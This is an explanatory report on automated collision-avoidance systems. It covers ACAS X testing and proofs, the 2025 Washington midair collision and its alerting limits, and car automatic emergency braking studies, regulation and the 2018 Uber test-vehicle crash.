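In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to ACAS X prototypes in encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side to look for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Such a comparison can reveal weaknesses in a system that performs better on average. The team gave the developers its findings while they could still change the design. But failures may remain even when the search finds no more.

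### Proofs and what they assume

A mathematical proof can cover every flight path that its assumptions allow. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models an encounter as a game between two aircraft. Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. In the new models it can manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely.

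They defined "safe regions", which are combinations of position and speed from which the aircraft can always avoid an NMAC. Proof-checking software confirmed that if an encounter starts inside such a region, the pilot has a manoeuvre that avoids an NMAC whatever the other aircraft does within set limits.

A simple calculation shows why the limits matter. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height when one receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Its pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of a g. If the other aircraft stays level, the climbing aircraft needs about 10.6 seconds from the alert to get 100 feet above it. If the other aircraft starts climbing at 500 feet per minute when the alert sounds, gaining the same separation takes nearly 16 seconds. An alert 12 seconds before the aircraft meet would therefore be early enough only if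 the other aircraft stayed level.

The proofs therefore assume that the other aircraft's acceleration is limited, that one's own aircraft can outmanoeuvre it, and that the pilot carries out a suitable manoeuvre. They do not prove that ACAS X always gives safe advice. Cleaveland and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify the real system directly, because its main table has more than 29 million regions between entries and creates at least half a trillion cases. Engineers can instead compare the table's advice with the safe regions. Neural-network versions of the table raise separate problems, which a later section covers.

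### Flight tests and deployment

Flight tests check whether the simulations resemble real flying. Developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two main series of tests. They used the results to correct their simulation tools and found several performance problems. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary US airspace led to changes in the timing of traffic advisories and the tracking software. A few hundred staged encounters can't establish that the system cuts collision risk to a few per cent of its original level, and Katz and colleagues say that developmental tests are not meant to.

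Regulators accepted the system based on this combined evidence. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made it an international standard in November 2022. Since 10 March 2025, the European Union (2025) has required large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. FlightGlobal describes the rule as the first major change to Europe's collision-avoidance requirements since 2015.

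Even after ACAS Xa was approved, EUROCONTROL could not say in April 2025 when the first aircraft equipped with it would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and it was unclear when manufacturers would supply the equipment. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide had TCAS II. Under Europe's ATM Master Plan, initial capability was expected at the end of 2025 and full capability only at the end of 2035. A 2026 commentary from the International Federation of Airworthiness states that an "AI-augmented system" whose instructions take priority over those of controllers is already on commercial aircraft. This system is probably ACAS Xa, but the commentary doesn't establish how many aircraft have it.

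Of the other versions, ACAS Xu has had standards since 2020 and ACAS sXu, for small drones, since 2022. EUROCONTROL expected standards for ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version, by autumn 2025. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports that only ACAS Xr consistently prevented the Washington collision in an MIT simulation.

### Model encounters and model pilots

The risk ratios for TCAS II alone range from 1.6% to 4.9% across studies, a spread far larger than the roughly 20% difference between ACAS Xa and TCAS II. The comparison between the systems is more trustworthy than the absolute figures because engineers run both through the same encounters. But the result could change if future traffic differs from the radar recordings. For new types of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be too few recordings to build a model, and researchers then have to rely on expert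 opinion.

A bigger concern is that the 2013 comparison simulated pilots with the standard response, which European radar data showed in only about a third of climb and descend RAs. In head-on encounters between level aircraft, the prototype also gave its first alert later than TCAS II. Alerting later avoids some unnecessary alerts but leaves a slow pilot less time to climb or descend. A pilot who waits five seconds and then climbs at half the required rate gains 250 feet if the alert comes 25 seconds before closest approach, but under 190 feet if it comes 20 seconds before. The large benefit when one pilot ignores an RA is encouraging, but that result doesn't cover encounters in which both pilots respond weakly.

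Confirming a 20% improvement from accidents alone would take thousands of years of flying at today's collision rate. Pilots' responses are much easier to measure. Like TCAS II, ACAS X broadcasts a report of every RA, so once enough aircraft carry ACAS X, researchers can repeat the radar studies to see whether crews follow its rarer, gentler instructions more often.

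## Alerts switched off by design: the Washington collision of 2025

Neither TCAS II nor ACAS Xa gives a resolution advisory (RA) close to the ground. Engineers built in this limit to spare crews nuisance alerts during take-off and landing. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River. The jet's crew received a warning 19 seconds before the collision, but no instruction on how to avoid it. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

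In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, says the main failures were the FAA's placement of a helicopter route next to a landing path and a habit of relying on pilots to keep apart by eye. It lists the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor.

### A helicopter route under a landing path

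Helicopter Route 4 followed the river past the airport and passed under the approach to runway 33. The FAA had set no procedure for separating helicopters on the route from planes on the approach, and it had not carried out the regular route reviews that its own rules required.

On this stretch helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet. Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed mistakenly thought that this kept them clear of landing aircraft. The collision happened at about 278 feet, so a helicopter at exactly 200 feet would have passed no more than about 80 feet beneath the jet, which still counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

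The NTSB traced the extra height to the helicopter's barometric altimeters, which infer height from air pressure, and to the Army's failure to tell pilots how large the altimeters' errors could be. Maintenance rules allowed an error of 50 feet at sea level, and the training standard let pilots deviate 100 feet from the intended altitude. These tolerances are harmless at 3,000 feet, but a 50-foot error would use up most of an 80-foot gap, and a 100-foot deviation would use up all of it.

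### The last two minutes

The jet's crew was heading for runway 1 when the controller asked them to circle to runway 33 instead, to make room for departures. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters on separate frequencies, so the jet and helicopter crews could hear the controller but not each other.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about a jet at 1,200 feet circling to runway 33. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording. The instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight and asks for visual separation, and the controller approves. |
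| 26 | A conflict alert begins on the controller's display. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 | The jet's crew receive a traffic advisory (TA). The aircraft are about one nautical mile apart. |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of its pilots presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks most of the instruction. |
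| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. |
| 6 | The instructor asks the pilot to move left, thinking that this is why the controller called. |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull up hard. |

Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes over responsibility for staying clear of it from the controller. When the instructor first accepted that responsibility, the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five aircraft approaching from the south. The NTSB concluded that the instructor never positively identified the jet. The crew had not heard that it was circling, so they expected it to land on runway 1, where it would have been no threat.

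The controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet nine seconds after the conflict alert, which was about the average delay in the European incidents described earlier. But the helicopter crew believed they had already dealt with the problem. The jet's crew could have broken off the landing, and the NTSB criticised the tower for not giving them a safety alert. The NTSB also wants conflict alerts to show controllers how serious each conflict is.

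### The same eyes twice

Visual separation removes much of the independence that ICAO wants between traffic control and collision avoidance, because pilots take over the controller's job of keeping aircraft apart by sight, and sight is also the fallback if they fail. Suppose each layer fails in one conflict in 100. Both would fail together once in 10,000 conflicts if the failures were unrelated, but once in 100 if the same mistaken identification defeated both.

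The jet's pilots also had a duty to watch for other aircraft, but they were flying a demanding turn at low altitude, and the helicopter's lights barely moved against the city lights. They saw the helicopter about a second before impact.

An Australian report from 1991, which the NTSB quotes, found that a traffic alert makes a pilot's visual search about eight times as effective. It described searching without an alert as a last resort, to be relied on only at low closing speeds. Apart from the darkness, conditions over the Potomac should have favoured visual search. The two aircraft were closing at about 200 knots, less than a third of the speed at Überlingen, and the controller had alerted the helicopter crew. But the crew matched the alert to the wrong set of lights.

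### Why the jet's crew got no instruction

TCAS II gives no RAs below 1,100 feet above the ground in a climb, or below 900 feet in a descent. The gap between the two limits presumably keeps RAs from switching on and off when an aircraft stays near one of them. Below 400 feet in a descent, a TA still appears on the display but makes no sound. The jet was at 448 feet when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic", and at its rate of descent, a TA six seconds later would have been silent.

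In the board presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) described the limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. Under the limits that designers first chose, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off triggered RAs in aircraft coming in to land, so changing the limits was a reasonable response in the 1980s. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which would prevent many of these alerts, but the NTSB points out that nobody adjusted the limits afterwards.

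The limit covers more of a landing than it may seem. An aircraft on the usual three-degree descent is at height $h$ when its distance from touchdown is

$$d=\frac{h}{\tan 3^\circ}$$

For 900 feet, the distance is about 17,200 feet, or 2.8 nautical miles, which an aircraft covers in 73 seconds at 140 knots. During that time TCAS II gives the crew information but no RAs, which they would have to follow. An autopilot able to fly RAs would therefore not have helped the jet.

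### What other equipment would have shown

The NTSB used recorded positions to work out when other systems would have alerted the two crews. An FAA circular estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and make the aircraft respond. Subtracting this from each warning time gives roughly the time a crew would have had to find the other aircraft.

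| Alert | Seconds before impact | Seconds left for searching |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In display in the jet, first alert | 59 | 46.5 |
| Tablet application in the helicopter | 48 | 35.5 |
| ADS-B In display in the jet, second alert | 35 | 22.5 |
| TA from ACAS Xa in the jet | about 27 | 14.5 |
| TA from TCAS II in the jet (the real one) | 19 | 6.5 |

The first ADS-B In alert would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", so the jet's pilots would have known where to look. TCAS II announces only that there is traffic, so a pilot has to look down at the display before looking outside. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but the jet could still have received it because ground stations relay the positions of nearby aircraft that have ordinary transponders.

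The tablet alert is the most instructive line in the table because the helicopter already carried the equipment for it. The crew had tablets with a traffic application, and one was connected to a portable ADS-B receiver. But their helmets could not receive the application's audio, and Army pilots told investigators that they did not watch tablets at low level on these routes because the flying was too demanding. The application also stops its spoken alerts below 250 feet, and at the moment in question the helicopter was nine feet above that. If the crew had kept to the 200-foot limit, they would have received no spoken alert even with suitable helmets.

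### The Lincoln Laboratory simulations

MIT Lincoln Laboratory then tested whether RAs could have prevented the collision. It simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each set of equipment, varying the sensors' measurement errors. The aircraft positions came from two sources, radar updated every 4.7 seconds and the NTSB's best second-by-second reconstruction of both flight paths. The simulated pilots did not respond to TAs but followed every RA after five seconds, or after three if the instruction later changed. The laboratory counted NMACs, not collisions.

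| Change | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS II in the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | more than 90% |
| Draft version of ACAS Xr in the helicopter, with the jet's limits unchanged | more than 50% |

Most of the benefit comes from lowering the altitude limit. The old TCAS II logic would have removed about two thirds of the risk if it had been allowed to operate. ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS II, so on its own it would have given the jet's crew eight more seconds of warning but no instruction. The previous section's claim that only ACAS Xr consistently prevented this collision can hold only under today's limits, and even there ACAS Xr reduced the risk by just over half, which is too little to call consistent prevention.

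A rough calculation shows that an RA would have had time to work. Suppose that 15 seconds before impact, the shortest notice TCAS II normally gives, the jet's crew had received an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If they had reacted after five seconds and accelerated upwards at a quarter of a g, they would have ended up about 260 feet above their actual path.

But the simulated pilots responded to RAs more reliably than real ones. In the American monitoring described earlier, pilots responded to only 56% of climb and descend RAs. If a pilot who does not respond gets no benefit, a 90% reduction shrinks to about 50%. The reduction could be even smaller on final approach, because pilots landing on parallel runways rarely followed a climb RA.

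The draft version of ACAS Xr also stops giving alerts at low altitude. Its cutoff is 200 feet, and helicopters on Route 4 were supposed to stay below that height. The laboratory expected a much larger benefit if designers lowered the cutoff to 100 feet.

The simulations also covered only one encounter, with small variations. They show that a lower limit would probably have helped over the Potomac, but they cannot show how many needless RAs it would cause on other evenings and at other airports.

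### The argument over equipment

The NTSB made 50 recommendations. It wants the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position. It also wants ACAS X on new and existing airliners, and ACAS Xr on helicopters around the busiest airports. It asks the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits for ACAS X and require them only if they prove safe.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, has said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). This is plausible, since a display would have shown the helicopter crew which jet was turning towards them. However, her claim goes further than the NTSB's simulations, which covered the alerts but not the crews' reactions to them. Crews are also not supposed to manoeuvre on a TA alone, and the FAA does not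 intend an ordinary ADS-B In display for collision avoidance.

Aircraft owners object to the cost and limited availability of the equipment. At the time of the accident, no manufacturer had a certified ADS-B In product for the type of jet involved. In January 2026 the NTSB reported that no ACAS Xa system was yet in operation, which contradicts the commentary quoted in the previous section. For years the FAA had encouraged ADS-B In without requiring it. Owners may recover some of the cost, though. American Airlines, for which the jet was flying, has fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 Airbus A321s and says that it made arrivals more efficient in two two-year trials.

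The helicopter's battalion supports the continuity of government in an emergency, and the military's concern is that broadcasting the battalion's flights could reveal where officials would go. The battalion's procedures therefore exempted sensitive missions from ADS-B Out and counted training flights to mission sites as sensitive. The accident flight was a pilot's annual evaluation.

The secrecy gained very little, because the helicopter's transponder was answering radar queries and public tracking websites could work out its position from the replies. Broadcasting the position would not have saved anyone that night either, since the jet had no receiver. The security argument against ADS-B In is also much weaker, because an aircraft can receive other aircraft's positions without revealing its own.

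### The bill in Congress

As of 9 December 2026, the requirement for ADS-B In was not yet law. The Senate unanimously passed its version, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025, and the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Negotiators agreed on the terms for civil aircraft in November but did not settle the military terms until 7 December, when leaders from both chambers announced a final text. They expected to attach it to a large year-end package, possibly the bill that funds the government. Both chambers still had to vote, and the president had to sign. Rose (2026) reported in *Lawmakers reach deal on aviation safety reforms* that the victims' families were pressing for a quick vote.

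Under the deal described in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026), aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out, including military ones, would need working ADS-B In by 31 December 2031, almost seven years after the collision. The military could no longer use its exemption for routine flights, proficiency flights or transport of other federal officials, though special missions would still be exempt. The NTSB wanted airlines to be required to fit ACAS X, but the bill calls only for an FAA plan to advance the technology.

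The bill's most important detail may be the kind of equipment it accepts. According to *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026), larger aircraft would need built-in systems with audible and visual alerts, but some others could use portable devices. That keeps the cost down for private owners, but it also means some crews could comply with equipment much like the Black Hawk's, which is useful only if they can hear it or have time to look at it.

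### How low should the limit be?

The simulated limit of 300 feet closely fits this accident, because the jet was still at 313 feet about a second before impact. A limit of 400 feet would have cut off new RAs some 13 seconds before the collision. If the helicopter route crossed the approach half as far from touchdown, helicopters would meet landing jets at around 150 feet, where even the 300-foot limit would rule out an RA.

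Lower limits also have drawbacks. TCAS II already gives aircraft using visual separation many RAs that pilots regard as a nuisance. Lower limits would produce more of these around an airport with many helicopters, and each would require a crew to abandon a landing at low height and climb towards any traffic above. IFALPA's 1,500-foot limit for automatic avoidance reflects a similar worry.

However, an alert is not necessarily a nuisance just because the two aircraft missed each other. If the helicopter had crossed a few seconds earlier or later, an RA to the jet's crew might have been recorded as unnecessary. The NTSB's finding that controllers relied too much on visual separation is a reason to doubt that all the encounters behind such alerts are harmless.

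Recorded traffic could provide most of the missing evidence. Engineers could run ACAS Xa on radar tracks from many airports, with the limit set at several heights, and count the NMACs it prevented and the landings it interrupted needlessly. Suppose, for illustration, that a lower limit would prevent one collision and cause 10,000 needless go-arounds. It would reduce accidents only if fewer than one in 10,000 of those go-arounds ended in an accident.

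Radar tracks can't show whether crews would obey an RA. To find out, airlines would need to give pilots an unexpected climb RA at 400 feet in a simulator, at night, with the runway in sight and the other aircraft hard to find. If most of them continued the landing, lowering the limit would achieve far less than the 90% in the simulation.

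## Cars: warnings, automatic braking and drivers who supervise

For years, car manufacturers sold some cars that only warned the driver of an imminent crash and others that warned and then braked, often with similar sensors. Crash records can therefore show how much depends on whether the driver or the car brakes, a comparison that aviation lacks. Manufacturers now also sell cars that steer and control their speed continuously while the driver watches, which makes the driver the backup.

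### Warning, braking and stopping distance

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses the same quantity as TCAS II, range divided by closing speed, which car engineers call time to collision. When this time falls below a threshold, the car sounds a warning. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds braking force. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes, in many designs lightly at first and then fully. The driver can usually cancel this by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator, which puts AEB at "act, with an override" on the scale of authority.

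With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and deceleration $a$, the distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 mph (22.4 metres per second), a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 36 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 34 metres before the brakes come on. If a lorry is standing 50 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once stops with 14 metres to spare, while the driver hits the lorry at about 37 mph.

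A warning would have to sound 3.1 seconds before the collision for that driver to stop in time. Many drivers who had already seen the lorry would not yet have started braking, so they would find the warning a nuisance. Automatic braking can wait until 1.6 seconds before the collision, when a car still approaching an obstacle is much less likely to avoid it without help.

Braking even 1.6 seconds before impact can interfere with some drivers, because a driver can often steer around an obstacle later than the car can stop for it. Moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, but the time needed for braking grows in proportion to speed. The two times are equal at about 28 mph. At 50 mph, if the system waits until the driver can no longer swerve, the car will hit the stopped lorry at about 33 mph. Braking that late is still useful because it removes more than half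 the car's kinetic energy, but to avoid the crash the system must brake while the driver may still be about to change lanes.

### Cars that warn and cars that brake

In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues compared cars with forward collision warning, cars with both the warning and AEB, and cars with neither. They counted only crashes in which the car ran into the back of another vehicle.

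| | All front-to-rear crashes | Those with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −16% (13% to 20%) | −19% (13% to 25%) |
| Warning and braking | −49% (48% to 50%) | −53% (51% to 54%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. For every 100 crashes that cars with neither feature would have, cars with a warning alone have 84 and cars with both features have 51. Braking therefore seems to prevent about 39% of the crashes that a warning does not. An earlier study, published in 2017 by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, the insurers' research body, found reductions of 27% with a warning alone and 50% with both. The two studies differ more on warnings alone (16% against 27%) than on the combination (49% against 50%), as one might expect if the benefit of a warning depends on who is driving.

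Nobody assigned these cars to drivers at random, though. Cars with only a warning tended to be older designs, and some had poorer sensors, so part of the gap may come from worse detection. Researchers can no longer settle this with new cars, because too few now have a warning without automatic braking.

### How the PARTS studies work

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds and analyses the data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers and police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Matching the two by vehicle identification number gave 7.7 million vehicles involved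 in crashes, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the features studied.

The researchers did not know how far each car had driven. As a substitute they counted how often another vehicle hit it from behind, which should depend on how much it is on the road and not on its own front sensors. Cars with AEB were the striking vehicle in 115,248 front-to-rear crashes and the struck vehicle in 364,432, a ratio of 0.316. For cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.756. The raw reduction is

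$$1-\frac{0.316}{0.756}\approx 58\%$$

But cars with AEB are newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons. Their drivers may also differ. So the researchers adjusted for factors including the driver's age and sex, alcohol and drugs, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type and model year. This lowered the estimate to 49% (confidence interval 48% to 50%).

The adjustment mattered far more for the other features. The raw column below follows from the study's crash counts.

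| Feature | Crashes counted | Raw reduction | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Running into the vehicle ahead | 58% | 49% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 26% | 9% |
| Lane warning plus brief steering corrections | Leaving the road | 32% | 5% |
| The same plus continuous lane centring | Leaving the road | 40% | 4% |

The effect of AEB on front-to-rear crashes is so large that confounding is unlikely to explain it. The 9% effect for pedestrians and cyclists, with an interval of 3% to 14%, is much less secure. Adjustment removed 17 percentage points, so a small further difference between drivers with and without AEB, of a kind police reports don't record, could account for the rest. The true effect could also be larger than 9% if the adjustment went too far. Model year is especially hard to adjust for because nearly all cars built since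 2020 have AEB. The researchers had to assume that the earlier trend towards fewer crashes continued, and subtract it.

The method would also exaggerate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind, because it uses those crashes to measure exposure. A separate PARTS study checked this by using the actual mileage of individual vehicles. It found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% using the crash-based method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. If AEB had greatly increased the number of cars hit from behind, the crash-based figure should have been clearly higher.

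None of the data show whether a feature was on at the time of the crash. The estimates therefore describe the effect of equipping cars with the feature, including cars whose drivers turn it off. The partnership reports only anonymous, combined results, so the public can't tell whether one manufacturer's automatic braking works much better than another's. The systems probably differ, since models that failed NHTSA's braking tests prevented fewer crashes on the road.

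### Newer cars and worse injuries

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance.

In November 2025 PARTS repeated the analysis by severity in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes with a moderate or worse injury by 55.3%, compared with 49.1% for all front-to-rear crashes. A car that brakes too late to avoid a collision still hits more slowly, which can turn an injury crash into one that only damages the vehicles, and the study cannot distinguish these milder crashes from prevented ones.

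For fatal and serious injuries the reduction was smaller, at 41.8%, with an interval of 36.2% to 46.9%. There were too few deaths to analyse separately. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems' designers did not plan for. For moderate or worse injuries, the estimated reduction rose from 49.1% in the oldest cars to 58.5% in the newest, but the report is inconsistent about whether the increase is statistically significant.

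The results for pedestrians and cyclists hardly varied with injury severity. Pedestrian AEB reduced crashes causing moderate or worse injury by 7.9% and crashes causing death or serious injury by 10.0% (interval 1.5% to 17.8%).

### Night, high speed and crossing traffic

Pedestrians are harder to brake for than cars because they can stop or turn within a step. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² has to start about 1.3 seconds before it would otherwise reach them. At that point, someone walking at 1.5 m/s is still almost two metres from the car's path and may be about to stop at the kerb. Braking for everyone in that position would mean braking constantly in towns, but the car can't stop in time if it waits until they step in front of it.

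Cicchino's 2022 study for IIHS found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but it found no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. PARTS found no difference between light and dark for pedestrian crashes, though its sample may have been too small to reveal one. Its sample of front-to-rear crashes was much larger, and there AEB was less effective in the dark, on wet roads, on curves, at intersections, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a heavy truck. The benefit fell by about 4% for each extra 1,000 pounds of the braking vehicle's rated weight and was especially small for heavy pickups.

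High speed is the clearest limit on automatic braking in track tests. *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New*, from the American motoring association AAA, compares cars from 2017 and 2018 with 2024 versions of the same models. In tests at up to 35 mph, the older cars avoided 51% of collisions and the newer ones avoided all of them. Three of the four newer cars also avoided a collision at 45 mph, but all three hit the target at 55 mph. Four cars are a small sample, but the result is consistent with stopping distances. A car needs 43 metres to stop from 55 mph, compared with 17 from 35 mph, so the system has to start braking while the obstacle is much further away.

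These systems mostly cannot handle crossing traffic. In AAA's 2022 tests, the cars failed to prevent any of the staged collisions with a vehicle crossing their path or with an oncoming vehicle during a left turn. The reduction of about half applies only to collisions with the vehicle ahead, not to crashes in general.

### Braking for nothing

Cars also brake when nothing is in the way, which drivers call phantom braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months, mostly while the car was controlling its own speed. In April 2024 it upgraded another investigation, of nearly three million Honda Accords and CR-Vs, after drivers reported that false braking had led to crashes and injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, because most drivers never file one and some who do may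 have missed a real hazard.

Manufacturers have also recalled cars for unnecessary automatic braking. Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3s in late 2019 because their software could falsely detect obstacles. In October 2021 Tesla withdrew a software update within about a day, then recalled nearly 12,000 cars, because a communication fault between two computer chips could trigger the emergency brakes. A software error of this kind reaches every car that has the update, so it can endanger more people than one bad driver can.

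False braking matters even when it is rare. American cars are in roughly one police-reported rear-end crash for every two million miles driven. If a system braked without cause once in 100,000 miles (an invented rate) and prevented half of those crashes, it would brake falsely about 40 times for each crash it prevented. That might still be worthwhile if most false brakings are brief and happen with nobody close behind. The mileage study suggests that false brakings have not caused a large increase in rear impacts, but drivers who switch the system off after a false braking also lose its protection against crashes.

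Designers can reduce false braking by making the system ignore doubtful detections, but it may then miss real obstacles. NHTSA found an example in Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, after two fatal night-time crashes in 2024 in which cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways. According to the agency's January 2025 summary, Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more, to limit false braking. This resembles the low-altitude limit on resolution advisories, except that a driver who trusts the cruise control may not know the limit exists.

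### The American braking rule

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. Its main requirements, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), are that a car avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. The rule also included two tests for false braking, one over a steel plate in the road and one between parked cars. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

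Nearly all new cars already have AEB, so the dispute is about how well it must work. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to change its rule, and the agency refused most of the changes in November 2024. Its Federal Register notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test. John Bozzella, head of the manufacturers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the decision "disastrous" and predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety. In January 2025 the association asked a federal court to review the rule. The case has been on hold since that February while the new administration reconsiders the rule.

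On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement is headlined *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is only a proposal, open to comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts it. NHTSA argues that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

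The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the federal plan to postpone automatic emergency braking in new cars an "unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group finds it odd that the department behind the plan is also speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

The regulator's claim of slow progress is consistent with the PARTS results, because AEB can prevent more crashes each year and still fail at 55 mph, seven miles per hour below the speed at which the rule requires it to avoid contact. Manufacturers are right that requiring earlier braking at high speed without better sensors would produce more false alarms. That is a reason to check false braking more thoroughly than two track tests can, but a weaker reason to delay the pedestrian requirements, where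 the benefit so far is smallest and manufacturers have the least reason to think present performance is good enough. Cars sold during any delay would also stay on the road for many years without having to meet the delayed requirements.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

With AEB, the driver drives and the machine is the backup. These roles were reversed in a Volvo that Uber had converted into a test vehicle, which drove itself with an operator in the driver's seat as the backup. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

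The NTSB reconstructed what the software did in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her. The class changes to "other", not moving. |
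| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times. |
| 2.6 | The class changes to "bicycle". |
| 1.5 | The class is "other" again. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The class is "bicycle", fully in the car's path. The software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause. |
| 0.2 | The pause ends. An alarm sounds and the car starts to slow gently. |

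The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept treating a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent false braking, giving the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. This rule gave up AEB's ability to make a crash less severe when it can't prevent it. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time the brakes need to build pressure. She would also have had slightly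 longer to get clear.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own AEB while Uber's system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with the AEB working. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator to prevent the collision, but she had been looking away from the road for about a third of the journey, mostly down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and braked only after it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, which removed someone who might have noticed that she was not watching.

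### Watching the road without driving

Unlike test operators, who are paid to watch, ordinary drivers use supervised driving automation partly to have less to do. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues gave 20 volunteers a car for a month. Those whose car could keep itself centred in its lane were more than twice as likely at the end as at the beginning to show signs of inattention, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but Parasuraman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the laboratory, where people stopped checking a system that had been reliable.

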